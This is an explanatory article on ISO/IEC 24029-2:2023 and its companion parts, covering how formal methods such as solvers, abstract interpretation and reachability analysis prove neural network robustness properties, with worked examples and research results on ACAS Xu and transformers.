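# ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023: using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks

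## What the standard is and how it relates to Part 1

ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, is an international standard on using mathematical proof to assess how well neural networks cope with changes in their inputs. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the 23-page document in August 2023 as the second part of a series on the robustness of neural networks. Its introduction gives the example of checking whether a network that has labelled a picture "car" gives it a different label when the value of some pixel changes.

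A neural network consists of simple processing elements joined by weighted links. Each element applies a non-linear function to the values it receives and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights. The network in the example takes pixel intensities as input, computes a probability for each label on a fixed list (car, airplane and so on) and returns the most probable label. Such a network is a mathematical function, however large it is, so the question about the pixel has a definite answer.

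Robustness is the ability of an AI system to maintain its performance when conditions vary. The variation can be as small as a changed pixel, but the standard is also meant to cover larger ones, such as different weather or lighting around a self-driving car, or a patient lying at a slightly different angle in a scanner. Some changes come from an adversary who wants the network to fail.

Testing every possible change to settle the pixel question is impractical, even for one image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, and in an 8-bit colour image each pixel can take 256³, or about 16.8 million, values. About 842 billion images therefore differ from the original in a single pixel, and testing them all at a thousand images a second would take nearly 27 years. If noise can change every pixel at once, there are too many cases for anyone to enumerate.

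Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving or refuting that it meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long used them on conventional software, and much more recently on neural networks. ISO/IEC presents them as a complement to statistical methods, which can provide evidence that a system maintains its performance but cannot prove it.

The engineer first needs a model, a formal description of every possible behaviour of the system. For the car classifier, this is the function *f* from pixels to labels, with the trained weights filled in. The engineer then states the requirement that *f*(*x*′) = "car" for every image *x*′ that differs from the original picture *x* in at most one pixel. Finally, the engineer runs a formal method, in practice a piece of software, to find out whether the model meets the requirement.

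The software can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A proof covers all 842 billion images without running the network on each one. A counterexample is a particular pixel and colour that change the label, and anyone can check it by running the network once. The result is inconclusive if the software runs out of time or uses an approximation of the network that is too coarse to give an answer. In that case, the network may be robust or may fail on one of the images.

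### From proposal to publication

The standard comes from SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, which is the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018 and had more than 800 experts by September 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024). The standard's editor was Arnault Ioualalen of Numalis, which sells verification tools for neural networks. SC 42 worked with JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, under the Vienna Agreement on technical cooperation between ISO and CEN.

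The project began with ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 2, *Formal methods methodology*. The proposal bears no date. Its number, N 478, places it after the subcommittee's first meeting, whose resolutions had the number N 78, and it must be older than the draft that went to a vote in July 2022. Its case for a standard rests on two weaknesses of neural networks. They have adversarial examples, meaning very small and specific changes to an input that alter the network's behaviour drastically. They also generalise unevenly, so good performance on some inputs is a poor guide to performance on others. Testing every input would be ideal, the proposers wrote, but there are too many. They held that engineers who turn to formal methods instead need answers to three questions:

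- Which property do they want the system to have, and how can they translate it into terms that formal methods can prove?
- How can they express, at a higher level, the properties they have checked?
- Which formal method suits the kind of property they need?

In the published standard, Clause 5 (on properties) and Clause 6 (on networks and methods) closely match the first and last of these questions. The question about expressing results at a higher level has no clause of its own, which is a pity because it probably matters most to a manager or regulator who has to act on a proof without reading it.

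National standards bodies voted on ISO/IEC's draft of Part 2 (2022) between 12 July and 4 October 2022. ISO registered a final draft in January 2023 and published the standard in August. Several passages changed between the 2022 draft and the published text. In the draft, the pixel question is whether the network "can" output a different label, which makes it clearer that one bad pixel is enough. The draft also defines a *model* as a "formal expression of a theory", but the published text uses those words to define *model checking*, a technique for checking a requirement against the states that a system can reach. This looks like an editing slip, and readers can ignore the published definition.

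### A survey and a standard

ISO/IEC published *Part 1: Overview* in March 2021 as a 31-page technical report, a type of document that informs and contains no requirements. It sorts methods of assessing robustness into three families. Statistical methods measure performance on datasets and can show, for example, how many defective units a system produces. Formal methods check whether a property can be proved over the whole domain of use, such as whether the system always stays within its safety bounds. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. The report describes statistical methods as the most common and says that in practice no method assesses robustness as a whole, so the evaluator has to combine the partial indicators each one gives.

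Part 1 also sets out a workflow that applies to all three families. The evaluator states the robustness goals, plans the tests, conducts them, analyses and interprets the outcome, and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the evaluator goes back to an earlier step. The three steps of a formal method fit within this workflow. CEN-CENELEC adopted Part 1 in December 2023, and BSI, the British standards body, has posted a proposal to do the same with Part 2.

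Part 2 covers only formal methods. As an International Standard, it can contain requirements, which ISO and IEC documents mark with "shall". They use "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. Standards are voluntary, so a requirement is binding only if a law or contract makes it so, or if a developer claims to conform.

The 2022 draft advises that a domain, the set of possible inputs to a network, needs a set of clearly defined attributes "to be of practical use". In the published version, ISO/IEC made this a requirement by using "shall", so a developer who leaves the attributes vague no longer conforms. The next two sentences, on specifying the domain sufficiently for the task and on using representative training data, use only "should", which makes them recommendations.

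Most of the requirements in Clause 5 oblige the developer to state the domain, the thresholds to check and the expected behaviour. Others govern comparisons between networks, which must perform the same task on the same domain. The clause then permits the developer to use the results to choose between models. None of these requirements sets a minimum level of robustness, so a developer could conform to Clause 5 while proving only that a network withstands a trivial amount of noise, provided that the documents made this clear.

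Users of Part 2 have to follow ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, and ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for machine learning systems, but not Part 1. Part 2 relies on ISO/IEC 22989 for its basic vocabulary and does not define robustness. It still uses ideas from Part 1 throughout. For example, the "maximum stable space" is one of the formal goals in Part 1, and the proposal for Part 2 names it as a metric worth building on. It appears in the published standard as the question "what is the largest stable domain?"

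The question is how far the inputs can move before the output changes. Suppose every pixel of the car picture may become brighter or darker by up to *r* levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The engineer wants the largest *r* for which the label is still "car" on every image in that range. Most verification software answers only yes-or-no questions, so the engineer has to narrow down the limit by trying different values. Suppose the software proves the requirement for *r* = 2 and finds a counterexample for *r* = 8. The engineer tries 5 and gets another counterexample, then tries 3 and gets a proof. If the result for 4 is inconclusive, the engineer can report only that the limit is 3 or 4.

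Even an exact limit would not show whether the network is robust. According to Part 1, stability is a strong indicator of robustness, but a system can have either one without the other. For example, a network that answers "car" to every picture is completely stable but useless.

### The parts still in preparation

Part 3 is meant to cover statistical methods, as Part 2 covers formal ones. SC 42 had taken it on by September 2024, and a status report held by the Bureau of Indian Standards records its move to a 36-month schedule. The full draft, ISO/IEC's *Part 3: Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (2025), is dated 8 December 2025. BSI issued it for comment in the United Kingdom on 2 February 2026, and the international vote closed on 28 April, according to ISO/IEC's project record. In June 2026 ISO's catalogue still listed that as its latest stage, so Part 3 is a draft and its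 wording can still change.

The draft of Part 3 cites Part 2 as a normative reference, so some or all of Part 2's content forms part of Part 3's requirements. Before running a formal method, someone has to specify exactly how the network should respond to a perturbation, which is a change in its input such as noise. A statistical method often does not need this specification, because the choice of test data implies the expected behaviour. For example, the evaluator might measure a speech recogniser's accuracy on clean and noisy recordings, and accept it if the drop is smaller than a threshold fixed beforehand.

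Users of statistical methods give up certainty. A method is sound if it never proves something false, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. In the draft, ISO/IEC notes that formal verification can be sound but may be incomplete, which is why some results are inconclusive. It uses the phrase "not sound" for statistical methods that estimate the probability that a network violates a robustness property. These methods can search the whole input space and find counterexamples, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist. The draft applies the phrase only to this group, though the same reasoning holds for any method that works from a sample.

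Plans for a further part are much less definite. In May 2024 SC 42 registered ISO/IEC's *Part 5: Applicability of the methodology to other artificial intelligence algorithms* (2024) as a preliminary work item, the stage before a committee decides whether to start a project. It would presumably extend the approach to techniques such as decision trees. The ISO/IEC JTC 1 business plan of September 2024 lists it among the new projects, and a meeting schedule held by the Bureau of Indian Standards includes a joint session on Parts 3 and 5. ISO's June 2026 catalogue lists neither Part 4 nor Part 5. The catalogue omits all preliminary items, so Part 5 may still be under consideration, but after two years it had not become an approved project.

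### What is free to read

About half of Part 2 is public. The free preview contains the introduction, Clauses 1 to 5 and the start of Clause 6, ending partway through a passage on verifying transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. ISO/IEC sells the complete text for 135 Swiss francs. It adds the rest of Clause 6, which describes the formal methods, and Clause 7, which covers the life cycle of a network.

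The public evidence of what those pages contain is the table of contents and the documents that cite them. For instance, the draft of Part 3 refers to subclause 7.4 of Part 2 for what happens to a network when its developers move it to hardware with different arithmetic. A reader can work out the subject of a subclause from such references, but not which of its sentences contain a "shall".

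## The domain and the four robustness properties

Clause 5 covers stating the requirement, the step between modelling a network and running a formal method on it. The developer first describes the domain and then chooses a property. A property is a statement about the network's behaviour over the domain that is either true or false, or can be measured. A criterion is the rule for judging whether the property holds. ISO/IEC describes four properties (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) and notes that new ones may emerge.

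### The domain and its attributes

An attribute is any characteristic that people or machines can distinguish quantitatively or qualitatively. ISO/IEC gives the example of a face-capture system, whose attributes include the size of the face (at least 40 by 40 pixels), how much of it is visible (typically more than 70%) and the angle of the camera. Attributes can also be non-numerical, such as the words in a sentence or the links in a graph.

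Developers use attributes to generate new inputs from existing ones, for example by rotating an image or replacing a word. The standard recommends bounding these attributes in the robustness specification. A verifier can't check robustness to rotation unless the specification gives a limit, such as 5 degrees.

ISO/IEC defines a bounded domain awkwardly, as a "set containing a finite number of objects". All 8-bit colour images with *n* pixels form such a set, because there are at most 256³ⁿ of them. Verification software usually works on boxes of real numbers instead. *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on a verifier of the same name, gives examples from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One box contains encounters in which the other aircraft is 250 to 400 feet away, with similar limits on two angles and two speeds. A mathematician would call this box bounded because every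 coordinate has limits, but it is unbounded under the standard's definition because there are infinitely many distances between 250 and 400 feet.

A proof over such a box can still conform. Clause 5 requires clearly defined attributes, so that the domain contains "bounded objects", meaning objects with a finite number of attributes. Each encounter in the box has five. The clause doesn't require the domain itself to be bounded in the standard's sense. A developer who writes "bounded domain" in a report should say which meaning they intend.

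Developers can also make a domain finite by rounding every input to the nearest point on a grid. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, trained networks for a similar collision avoidance task and added this rounding step. The grid has 860,672 points, and their computer ran the larger of two networks on all of them in 0.866 seconds. Only 60 points were relevant to the property they were checking. The result is exact for the network with the rounding step, but does not show how the original network behaves between grid points. The method also depends on having few inputs. These networks take five numbers, whereas a 224 by 224 colour image consists of 150,528.

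### Local and global robustness

Local robustness concerns the inputs around one sample from the test dataset. In ISO/IEC's example, the network has correctly classified an image as a car, and the property holds if it also classifies the image as a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees.

Researchers more often let every input value move independently by a small amount ε. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines the property for a network *f* and an input *x* in this way:

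for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, *f* gives *x*′ and *x* the same label.

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, here the largest change in any single value. Rotation is a different kind of perturbation, with a single attribute, the angle. Even a small turn can change a pixel at the edge of the car from black to white, so robustness to faint noise and robustness to rotation need separate proofs.

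A local guarantee also covers only the surroundings of one input, such as a photograph of a car, and doesn't necessarily extend to the next photograph. Designers ideally want to know about the surroundings of all relevant inputs, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

Global robustness properties give guarantees over all possible inputs. ISO/IEC considers them easier to specify when each input has its own meaning, and mentions aircraft collision avoidance, where a developer can list the valid distances, angles and speeds. Specifying which combinations of pixels make a valid photograph is much harder. *Reluplex* includes one property that is global in this sense, for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. Under this property, the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, for any distance up to 60,760 feet, any angle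 and the full range of speeds. The verifier timed out before it could settle whether the property holds.

In research papers, "global robustness" often means that any two inputs that are close together get similar outputs, wherever they lie. To check this, a verifier has to compare two runs of the network, which is why *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls the specification relational. The standard's wording is broad enough to cover both meanings, so "global robustness" is ambiguous unless defined.

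If "similar outputs" means "the same label", no useful classifier can meet this requirement, because inputs on either side of the boundary between two labels can be arbitrarily close. One remedy is to consider only confident predictions. An earlier definition prohibited small perturbations from changing the label of a confident prediction. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found this too strict and required agreement only where both predictions are confident. Their version makes sense if, for example, a person reviews the unconfident predictions.

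### Stability

A stability property expresses how far the output stays the same while the inputs vary over a domain. A developer who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs has to state such a property. Its criterion must specify the domain, the space of output values and the expected stability. The criterion must also apply to the whole domain, so passing on every image in a validation set isn't enough.

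A network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is active when the number it receives is positive. The network chooses class A if *y* is positive and class B otherwise. For the input (1, 0.5), *h*₁ is 1.5, *h*₂ is 0.5 and *y* is 1.0, so the label is A. Athavale and colleagues use the same two hidden units in their example but add their outputs, so the result is never negative.

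Suppose each coordinate can move by up to *e* = 0.3. The domain is then the box with *x*₁ between 0.7 and 1.3 and *x*₂ between 0.2 and 0.8. The possible labels are A and B, and the property is that the label is A everywhere in the box. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 0.9, so *h*₁ is always active. The rest depends on which input is larger:

- If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies between 0.4 and 1.6.
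- If *x*₁ is less than *x*₂, then *h*₂ is zero and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. Both inputs must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, so *y* lies between 1.4 and 1.6.

These cases cover the whole box, so *y* stays between 0.4 and 1.6 and the label is always A. The range is exact, because the input (1, 0.2) gives 0.4 and (1, 0.8) gives 1.6.

The same argument works for every *e* below 0.5, because both inputs stay positive and *y* is either twice *x*₂ or the sum of the two inputs. At *e* = 0.5, *x*₂ can reach zero, which makes *y* zero and changes the label to B. The answer to the open-ended question about the largest stable domain is therefore any *e* below 0.5.

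ISO/IEC recommends stability criteria for any decision a network makes, such as classification or identification. The developer has to know the correct output, from a simulation if necessary, and that output should be nearly the same across the domain.

That last condition rules out chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones. A network that forecasts such a system accurately has to give very different outputs for similar inputs, so stability would be a fault. The standard therefore advises against using a stability property there, but adds that it can still be used to compare networks. Such a comparison would show which network's outputs vary less, but not which network is better, since the steadier one may well be less accurate on a chaotic system.

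### Sensitivity

A sensitivity property describes how much the output varies. Developers also use sensitivity analysis to look for the inputs that cause the variation, and they compare the result with what is already known about how the system should perform. The criterion must define the domain and the thresholds to check, and is usually a maximum variation. ISO/IEC considers sensitivity especially suitable for regression and interpolation, where the output is a number that the developer can often compare directly with the correct value.

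In the example, *y* moves by at most 0.6 from its normal value of 1.0 when *e* is 0.3. A criterion that allows a variation of 0.6 therefore holds, while one that allows only 0.5 fails, with (1, 0.2) as a counterexample. The label is still A everywhere in the box, so the change in *y* may not matter if the developer uses only the label, but it probably matters if *y* sets a dose or a steering angle.

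The two-input network also has a global guarantee that if any two inputs differ by at most δ in each coordinate, their outputs differ by at most 2δ. This follows because *y* is 2*x*₂, *x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₁ or zero, depending on which units are active. The labels have no such guarantee, since (1, 0.01) belongs to class A and (1, −0.01) to class B.

### Relevance

To assess relevance, a method ranks the inputs by their impact on each output, and the developer checks whether the ranking fits a required order. ISO/IEC recommends this for tasks that a human could do, because people can then judge whether the network is right for the right reasons. They might check that the pixels with the most impact on the label "vehicle" are on the wheels, or that the network bases its prediction of imminent engine failure on an overheating alarm. Relevance criteria can apply to classification, detection,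 interpolation and regression.

The requirements for the criterion are weaker than for stability and sensitivity. It "should" present the domain and the expected results, or at least a method for evaluating the results if nobody can define them in advance.

Both units in the example are active at the normal input and in most of the box for *e* = 0.3. There, *y* = 2*x*₂, so *x*₂ matters and *x*₁ does not. In the corner where *x*₁ is less than *x*₂, about 1.4% of the box's area, *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, so *x*₁ and *x*₂ matter equally. The requirement "*x*₂ always matters more than *x*₁" therefore holds at the normal input but fails over the domain. A tool that explains one input point at a time could easily miss this failure.

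Verifiers can help rank inputs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes robustness checks in which only chosen inputs may vary. In the example, if *x*₂ stays at 0.5, *x*₁ must fall by 1.5 before the label changes. If *x*₁ stays at 1, *x*₂ must fall by only 0.5, so *x*₂ ranks first on this measure too.

A proof of the ranking doesn't show whether the ranking is a good one. ISO/IEC acknowledges that experts may disagree about relevance, since two networks can have very different rankings that are both acceptable. It recommends including an agreed way to resolve conflicts in the comparison protocol and suggests a vote, but Clause 5 doesn't specify who votes or how large a majority they need. The result of a vote is still expert judgement and lacks the certainty of a proof. The developer can turn the decision into a new requirement and automate later checks against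 it.

### Comparing two networks

Developers may use stability, sensitivity and relevance criteria to compare networks. For the comparison to be accurate, three conditions apply:

- The networks perform the same task.
- The developer uses the criterion on the same domain.
- The criterion proves the same objective for each network.

Proofs for *e* = 0.3 on one network and *e* = 0.1 on another would violate the second condition because the boxes differ. For stability, the conditions only described a fair comparison in ISO/IEC's 2022 draft, but they became requirements in the published text.

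Comparing two networks that meet all three conditions can still give a misleading result. A "seed" determines the random numbers from which training starts, and the certified robustness of otherwise identical networks can vary enormously with the seed, as the title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* indicates. A developer who compares one trained network of each design may therefore mistake a difference between seeds for a difference between designs. It would be safer to train several networks of each design with different seeds and check them around many inputs.

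### Reachability

Reachability applies to networks that control an agent, such as an aircraft, over many steps. It describes whether the agent can get into a certain set of states, which may be failure states to avoid or goal states to reach. The developer needs a model of the environment that describes how each action affects the next state. The result is a yes or no if the environment is deterministic, and a probability if chance plays a part. The criterion should hold for a given set of initial states, which the developer can specify or find using formal methods.

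The *Reluplex* verifier proved that 42 ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching within a certain range of distances and speeds, but this property of single outputs doesn't prove that the aircraft avoid each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the networks and the aircraft together. In their model, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect and the other aircraft follows each advisory immediately. In the initial states, the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. The failure states are near collisions, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude.

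They worked backwards from the failure states and usually found a near collision in under a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. They proved safety only for a version of the system with rounded inputs, and only at restricted speeds. One proof covers every case in which the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Another fixes the aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. They found another near collision with the aircraft flying at 964 feet per second.

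Unlike those in the environment model, real intruders turn and real sensors are noisy, so the safety proofs may not hold in an actual flight. The near collisions are harder to dismiss because they occurred under conditions that favoured the system.

### Two apparent drafting slips

The standard defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. The note below the definition in the published version contradicts it, describing a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". In ISO/IEC's draft, the note describes sensitivity as responding to informative changes, which agrees with the definition. The published note closely follows the one for stability, where "less likely" is correct, so an editor probably carried the phrase over when it should have been "more likely".

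The other error is that the published standard gives the definition of "model" under the term "model checking". In the draft, the term is "model", followed by "model checking" in angle brackets, apparently to show the field in which "model" has this meaning. The published entry probably dropped "model" by mistake and kept the field as the term. Both errors appear in the official preview of the ISO/IEC text, and the catalogue page for ISO/IEC 24029-2 shows no corrigendum.

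### No pass mark

The public text does not specify a minimum for *e*, a maximum for the variation in the output, or how many sample inputs to check. The developer chooses the domain and the threshold.

There is a good case for this, because the same text has to serve medical scanners, self-driving cars, language processing and engine maintenance, and a limit of 0.3 means nothing until someone says what the input measures. Even one network may need several limits. When *Reluplex*'s developers tested five arbitrary inputs to an ACAS Xu network, they proved that the advice was stable for changes of up to 0.1 around three of them, but found a counterexample at 0.05 around another. They concluded that acceptable thresholds had to be set individually. A regulator or customer who knows the application can do that better than an international committee.

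A developer can pass easily by choosing a trivial domain. With *e* = 0.001, the output of the example network stays between 0.998 and 1.002 and the label is always A. Stating this is enough for Clause 5, but the proof is worthless in practice if the sensor is routinely wrong by 0.6. The developer can also pick an easy sample. The limit is 0.5 around (1, 0.5) but only 0.01 around (1, 0.01). The recommendation to specify the domain sufficiently for the task does not prevent either choice.

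Another risk is that people change their view of what is acceptable once they have seen the result. One ACAS Xu property in *Reluplex* was that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The property failed on 35 of 36 networks, and the developers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. They may well have been right, but a reader can't easily tell whether a reason given after the result is sound or just convenient.

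ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, which covers statistical methods, also sets no universal thresholds, but it requires the organisation to fix its own before the assessment and justify them in the documentation. Clause 5 of Part 2 requires neither. Leaving out a universal pass mark was reasonable, but ISO/IEC could still have required developers to justify their domain and threshold in advance.

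## The verification methods and what they can prove today

Subclause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 lists solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking as ways to prove or refute a property once the developer has fixed its domain and criterion. Part 1 already covered solvers and abstract interpretation, alongside uncertainty analysis and optimisation. Reachability analysis and model checking are new in Part 2. The methods differ mainly in whether they are sound (they never prove something false) and complete (they always reach an answer, given enough time).

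### Solvers

The engineer writes the network, the domain and the negation of the property as one set of constraints, and a solver searches for an input that satisfies all of them. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver can show that there is none, the property holds.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver automatically combines case analysis with arithmetic. In the example network, *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂, where *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂). For inputs within *e* = 0.3 of (1, 0.5), the solver looks for a point where *y* is zero or less, which would change the label from A to B. It checks the same two cases as the proof by hand, with the second unit active or inactive, and finds no such point in either.

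A network with *n* ReLU units can have 2ⁿ cases to check, and the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks have 300 units each, which makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. *Reluplex* avoids most of this work by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It lets some units violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only when the repairs don't resolve the violations. But the same paper shows that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

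Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) turns each choice between cases into a variable *d* that must be 0 or 1. The second unit in the example receives *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so the constraints are:

*h*₂ ≥ 0, *h*₂ ≥ *z*, *h*₂ ≤ 1.1*d*, *h*₂ ≤ *z* + 0.1(1 − *d*)

Setting *d* = 1 forces *h*₂ to equal *z*, and *d* = 0 forces *h*₂ to be zero. The solver then finds the exact minimum of *y*, which is 0.4.

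Both kinds of solver are sound and complete for piecewise linear networks if the arithmetic is exact and the solver has enough time. In practice, many runs reach a time limit before they finish.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation replaces the inputs with a simple shape that contains them all, and pushes the shape through the network layer by layer. After each layer, the new shape must contain every value that the layer can produce. This makes the method sound, which according to *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) means that if everything in the final shape satisfies the property, so does the network. But the shape usually also contains values that the network can't produce. If some of those violate the property, the result is inconclusive, so the method is incomplete on its own.

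The simplest shape is an interval for each number. On the example network, interval arithmetic gives these bounds:

| *e* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Proof |
| 0.3 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 0 to 1.1 | −0.2 to 2.1 | Inconclusive |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 2.7 | 0 to 1.7 | −1.4 to 2.7 | Inconclusive |

The property is true at 0.3 and false at 0.6, but the intervals are inconclusive in both cases. To show that it is false at 0.6, the engineer has to find a counterexample by other means, such as running the network on (1, −0.1), which gives *y* = −0.2.

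The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as independent. At *e* = 0.3, the lower bound of −0.2 comes from subtracting the largest *h*₂ (1.1) from the smallest *h*₁ (0.9). These values can't occur together, because *h*₂ is largest when *x*₁ is 1.3 and *h*₁ is smallest when *x*₁ is 0.7.

One remedy, called branch and bound, is to split the box and bound each part separately. If *x*₁ is between 0.7 and 1, *h*₁ is at least 0.9 and *h*₂ at most 0.8. If *x*₁ is between 1 and 1.3, *h*₁ is at least 1.2 and *h*₂ at most 1.1. In both halves *y* is at least 0.1, so one split turns the inconclusive result into a proof. Splitting on whether each ReLU unit is active can make the method complete for ReLU networks, but it brings back the solvers' problem of too many cases.

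Another remedy is the zonotope, which keeps track of what the numbers have in common by writing each one as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. At *e* = 0.3, *x*₁ = 1 + 0.3*a* and *x*₂ = 0.5 + 0.3*b*. Both hidden units then contain the same *a*, and most of it cancels in the subtraction. Zonotopes are exact for linear steps and for ReLU units that are always active or always inactive. For any other ReLU unit, the verifier adds a new unknown to cover the error. With the usual choice of error term, the zonotope bounds *y* between 0.35 and 1.64, close to the exact range of 0.4 to 1.6. Zonotopes prove the property for *e* up to about 0.41, compared with 0.25 for intervals and a true limit of 0.5.

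### Reachability analysis and model checking

Reachability analysis applies the same idea to a network that acts repeatedly. The engineer starts with a set of initial states, computes every action the network could take there, and uses the environment model to find the set of possible next states. Repeating this gives the states the agent can reach after two steps, three steps and so on. If none of these sets contains a failure state, the system is safe for that number of steps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a tool called CORA that can analyse, for instance, whether a network-controlled car keeps a safe distance.

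If each set is slightly too large, the errors build up from step to step, and the analysis may report a collision that could never happen. Such an analysis is sound but incomplete. Some tools can compute exact sets for ReLU networks by splitting the sets into pieces, but the number of pieces can grow very large.

The standard's heading for the other kind of reachability analysis refers to "non-deterministic" environments, while Clause 5 calls them "stochastic". Specialists in formal methods usually distinguish the two. A non-deterministic model lists several possible next states without saying how likely they are, whereas a stochastic one gives their probabilities. Clause 5 asks for a probability, so it must mean the stochastic kind. For a network *f*, the probability of failing within *k* steps from state *s* is

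*P*ₖ(*s*) = Σ Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *f*(*s*)) · *P*ₖ₋₁(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. *P* is always 1 in a failure state, and *P*₀ is 0 elsewhere. If every step carries a 10% risk of failure, for example, the risk over two steps is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. When there are infinitely many states, the analyst can group them into cells and assume the worst state in each. This gives a sound upper limit on the risk, though possibly a very pessimistic one.

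Model checking explores the states a system can reach to check whether it meets a requirement, often about the order of events, such as "a warning always comes before a shutdown". It is sound and complete for a finite model if the computer has enough time and memory. A neural network that works with real numbers usually has to be simplified first, and how far the proof applies to the original network depends on how accurately the simplified model represents it.

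### The architectures in Clause 6

ISO/IEC discusses methods for piecewise linear, binarized, recurrent and transformer networks, and notes that the list isn't exhaustive.

Piecewise linear networks use only operations such as ReLU, convolution and max pooling, so their inputs fall into regions on which the output is a linear function, which suits solvers well. ISO/IEC states that most current networks are piecewise linear, but it gives no count or source. The claim is doubtful today because transformers, which underlie language models and many newer vision systems, are not piecewise linear. About 16 of the 24 regular benchmarks in the 2026 competition contain only piecewise linear networks, but this is weak evidence about the networks that people use, since researchers tend to pick problems that their tools can handle. The claim is more likely to hold for small controllers and older image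 classifiers.

Binarized networks restrict most of their numbers to two values, which saves memory and energy. An engineer can translate such a network exactly into a Boolean formula and give it to a solver, but verification has been difficult in practice. The competition included three traffic-sign networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, two of which contain some real-valued parameters. The best tool found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved robustness for any of the others. The entrants were mostly general-purpose tools, so a specialised Boolean method might do better.

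Recurrent networks read a sequence step by step and update an internal state, which can take infinitely many values. ISO/IEC describes training a finite automaton as a "shadow model" of the network and then model checking the automaton. The automaton approximates the network, so proving a property of the automaton does not by itself prove it for the network. Abstract interpretation avoids this problem by analysing the network itself. According to ISO/IEC, researchers have used it to prove local robustness for recurrent networks that classify images, audio and motion-sensor data.

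### Why transformers are hard to verify

The core of a transformer is self-attention, in which each part of the input, such as a word, gathers information from all the others. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the calculation as

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*,

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are matrices computed from the input, *d* is a fixed number and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

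Self-attention is harder to verify than an ordinary layer, which only multiplies varying numbers by fixed weights. It multiplies two numbers that both vary, divides by a third to normalise the attention weights, and then multiplies again. The output for each word also depends on every word in the input. The standard calls these difficulties "cross-nonlinearity" and "cross-position dependency", and attributes a method for dealing with them to its Reference 23. That reference is almost certainly *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses the same two terms, and the standard's description of the method follows the paper's nearly word for word.

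Their method divides each transformer layer into sub-layers and calculates bounds from the first to the last. Each sub-layer performs one of three kinds of operation:

- Linear transformations need no approximation.
- For a nonlinear function of one variable, such as ReLU or the exponential, the method finds one straight line below the curve and one above it.
- For a product of two variables in self-attention, it uses planes instead of lines.

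If *u* lies between 1 and 3 and *v* between 2 and 4, the plane 2*u* + *v* − 2 is never above the product *uv*. The two are equal at (1, 2), but at (3, 4) the plane gives 8 when the product is 12. Such errors feed into the next layer and grow there.

Shi and colleagues tested the method by changing one word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, in models that classify reviews as positive or negative. They compared the largest change they could certify as leaving the label the same with the distance to the nearest word that altered it. On Yelp reviews, using Euclidean distance, the certified change averaged 48% of that distance for a one-layer model but only 7% for a three-layer model. Plain interval bounds certified changes about 1,500 times smaller for one layer and 100 million times smaller for three. The researchers left out BERT, a large language model by the standards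 of the time, because it was too hard to verify tightly.

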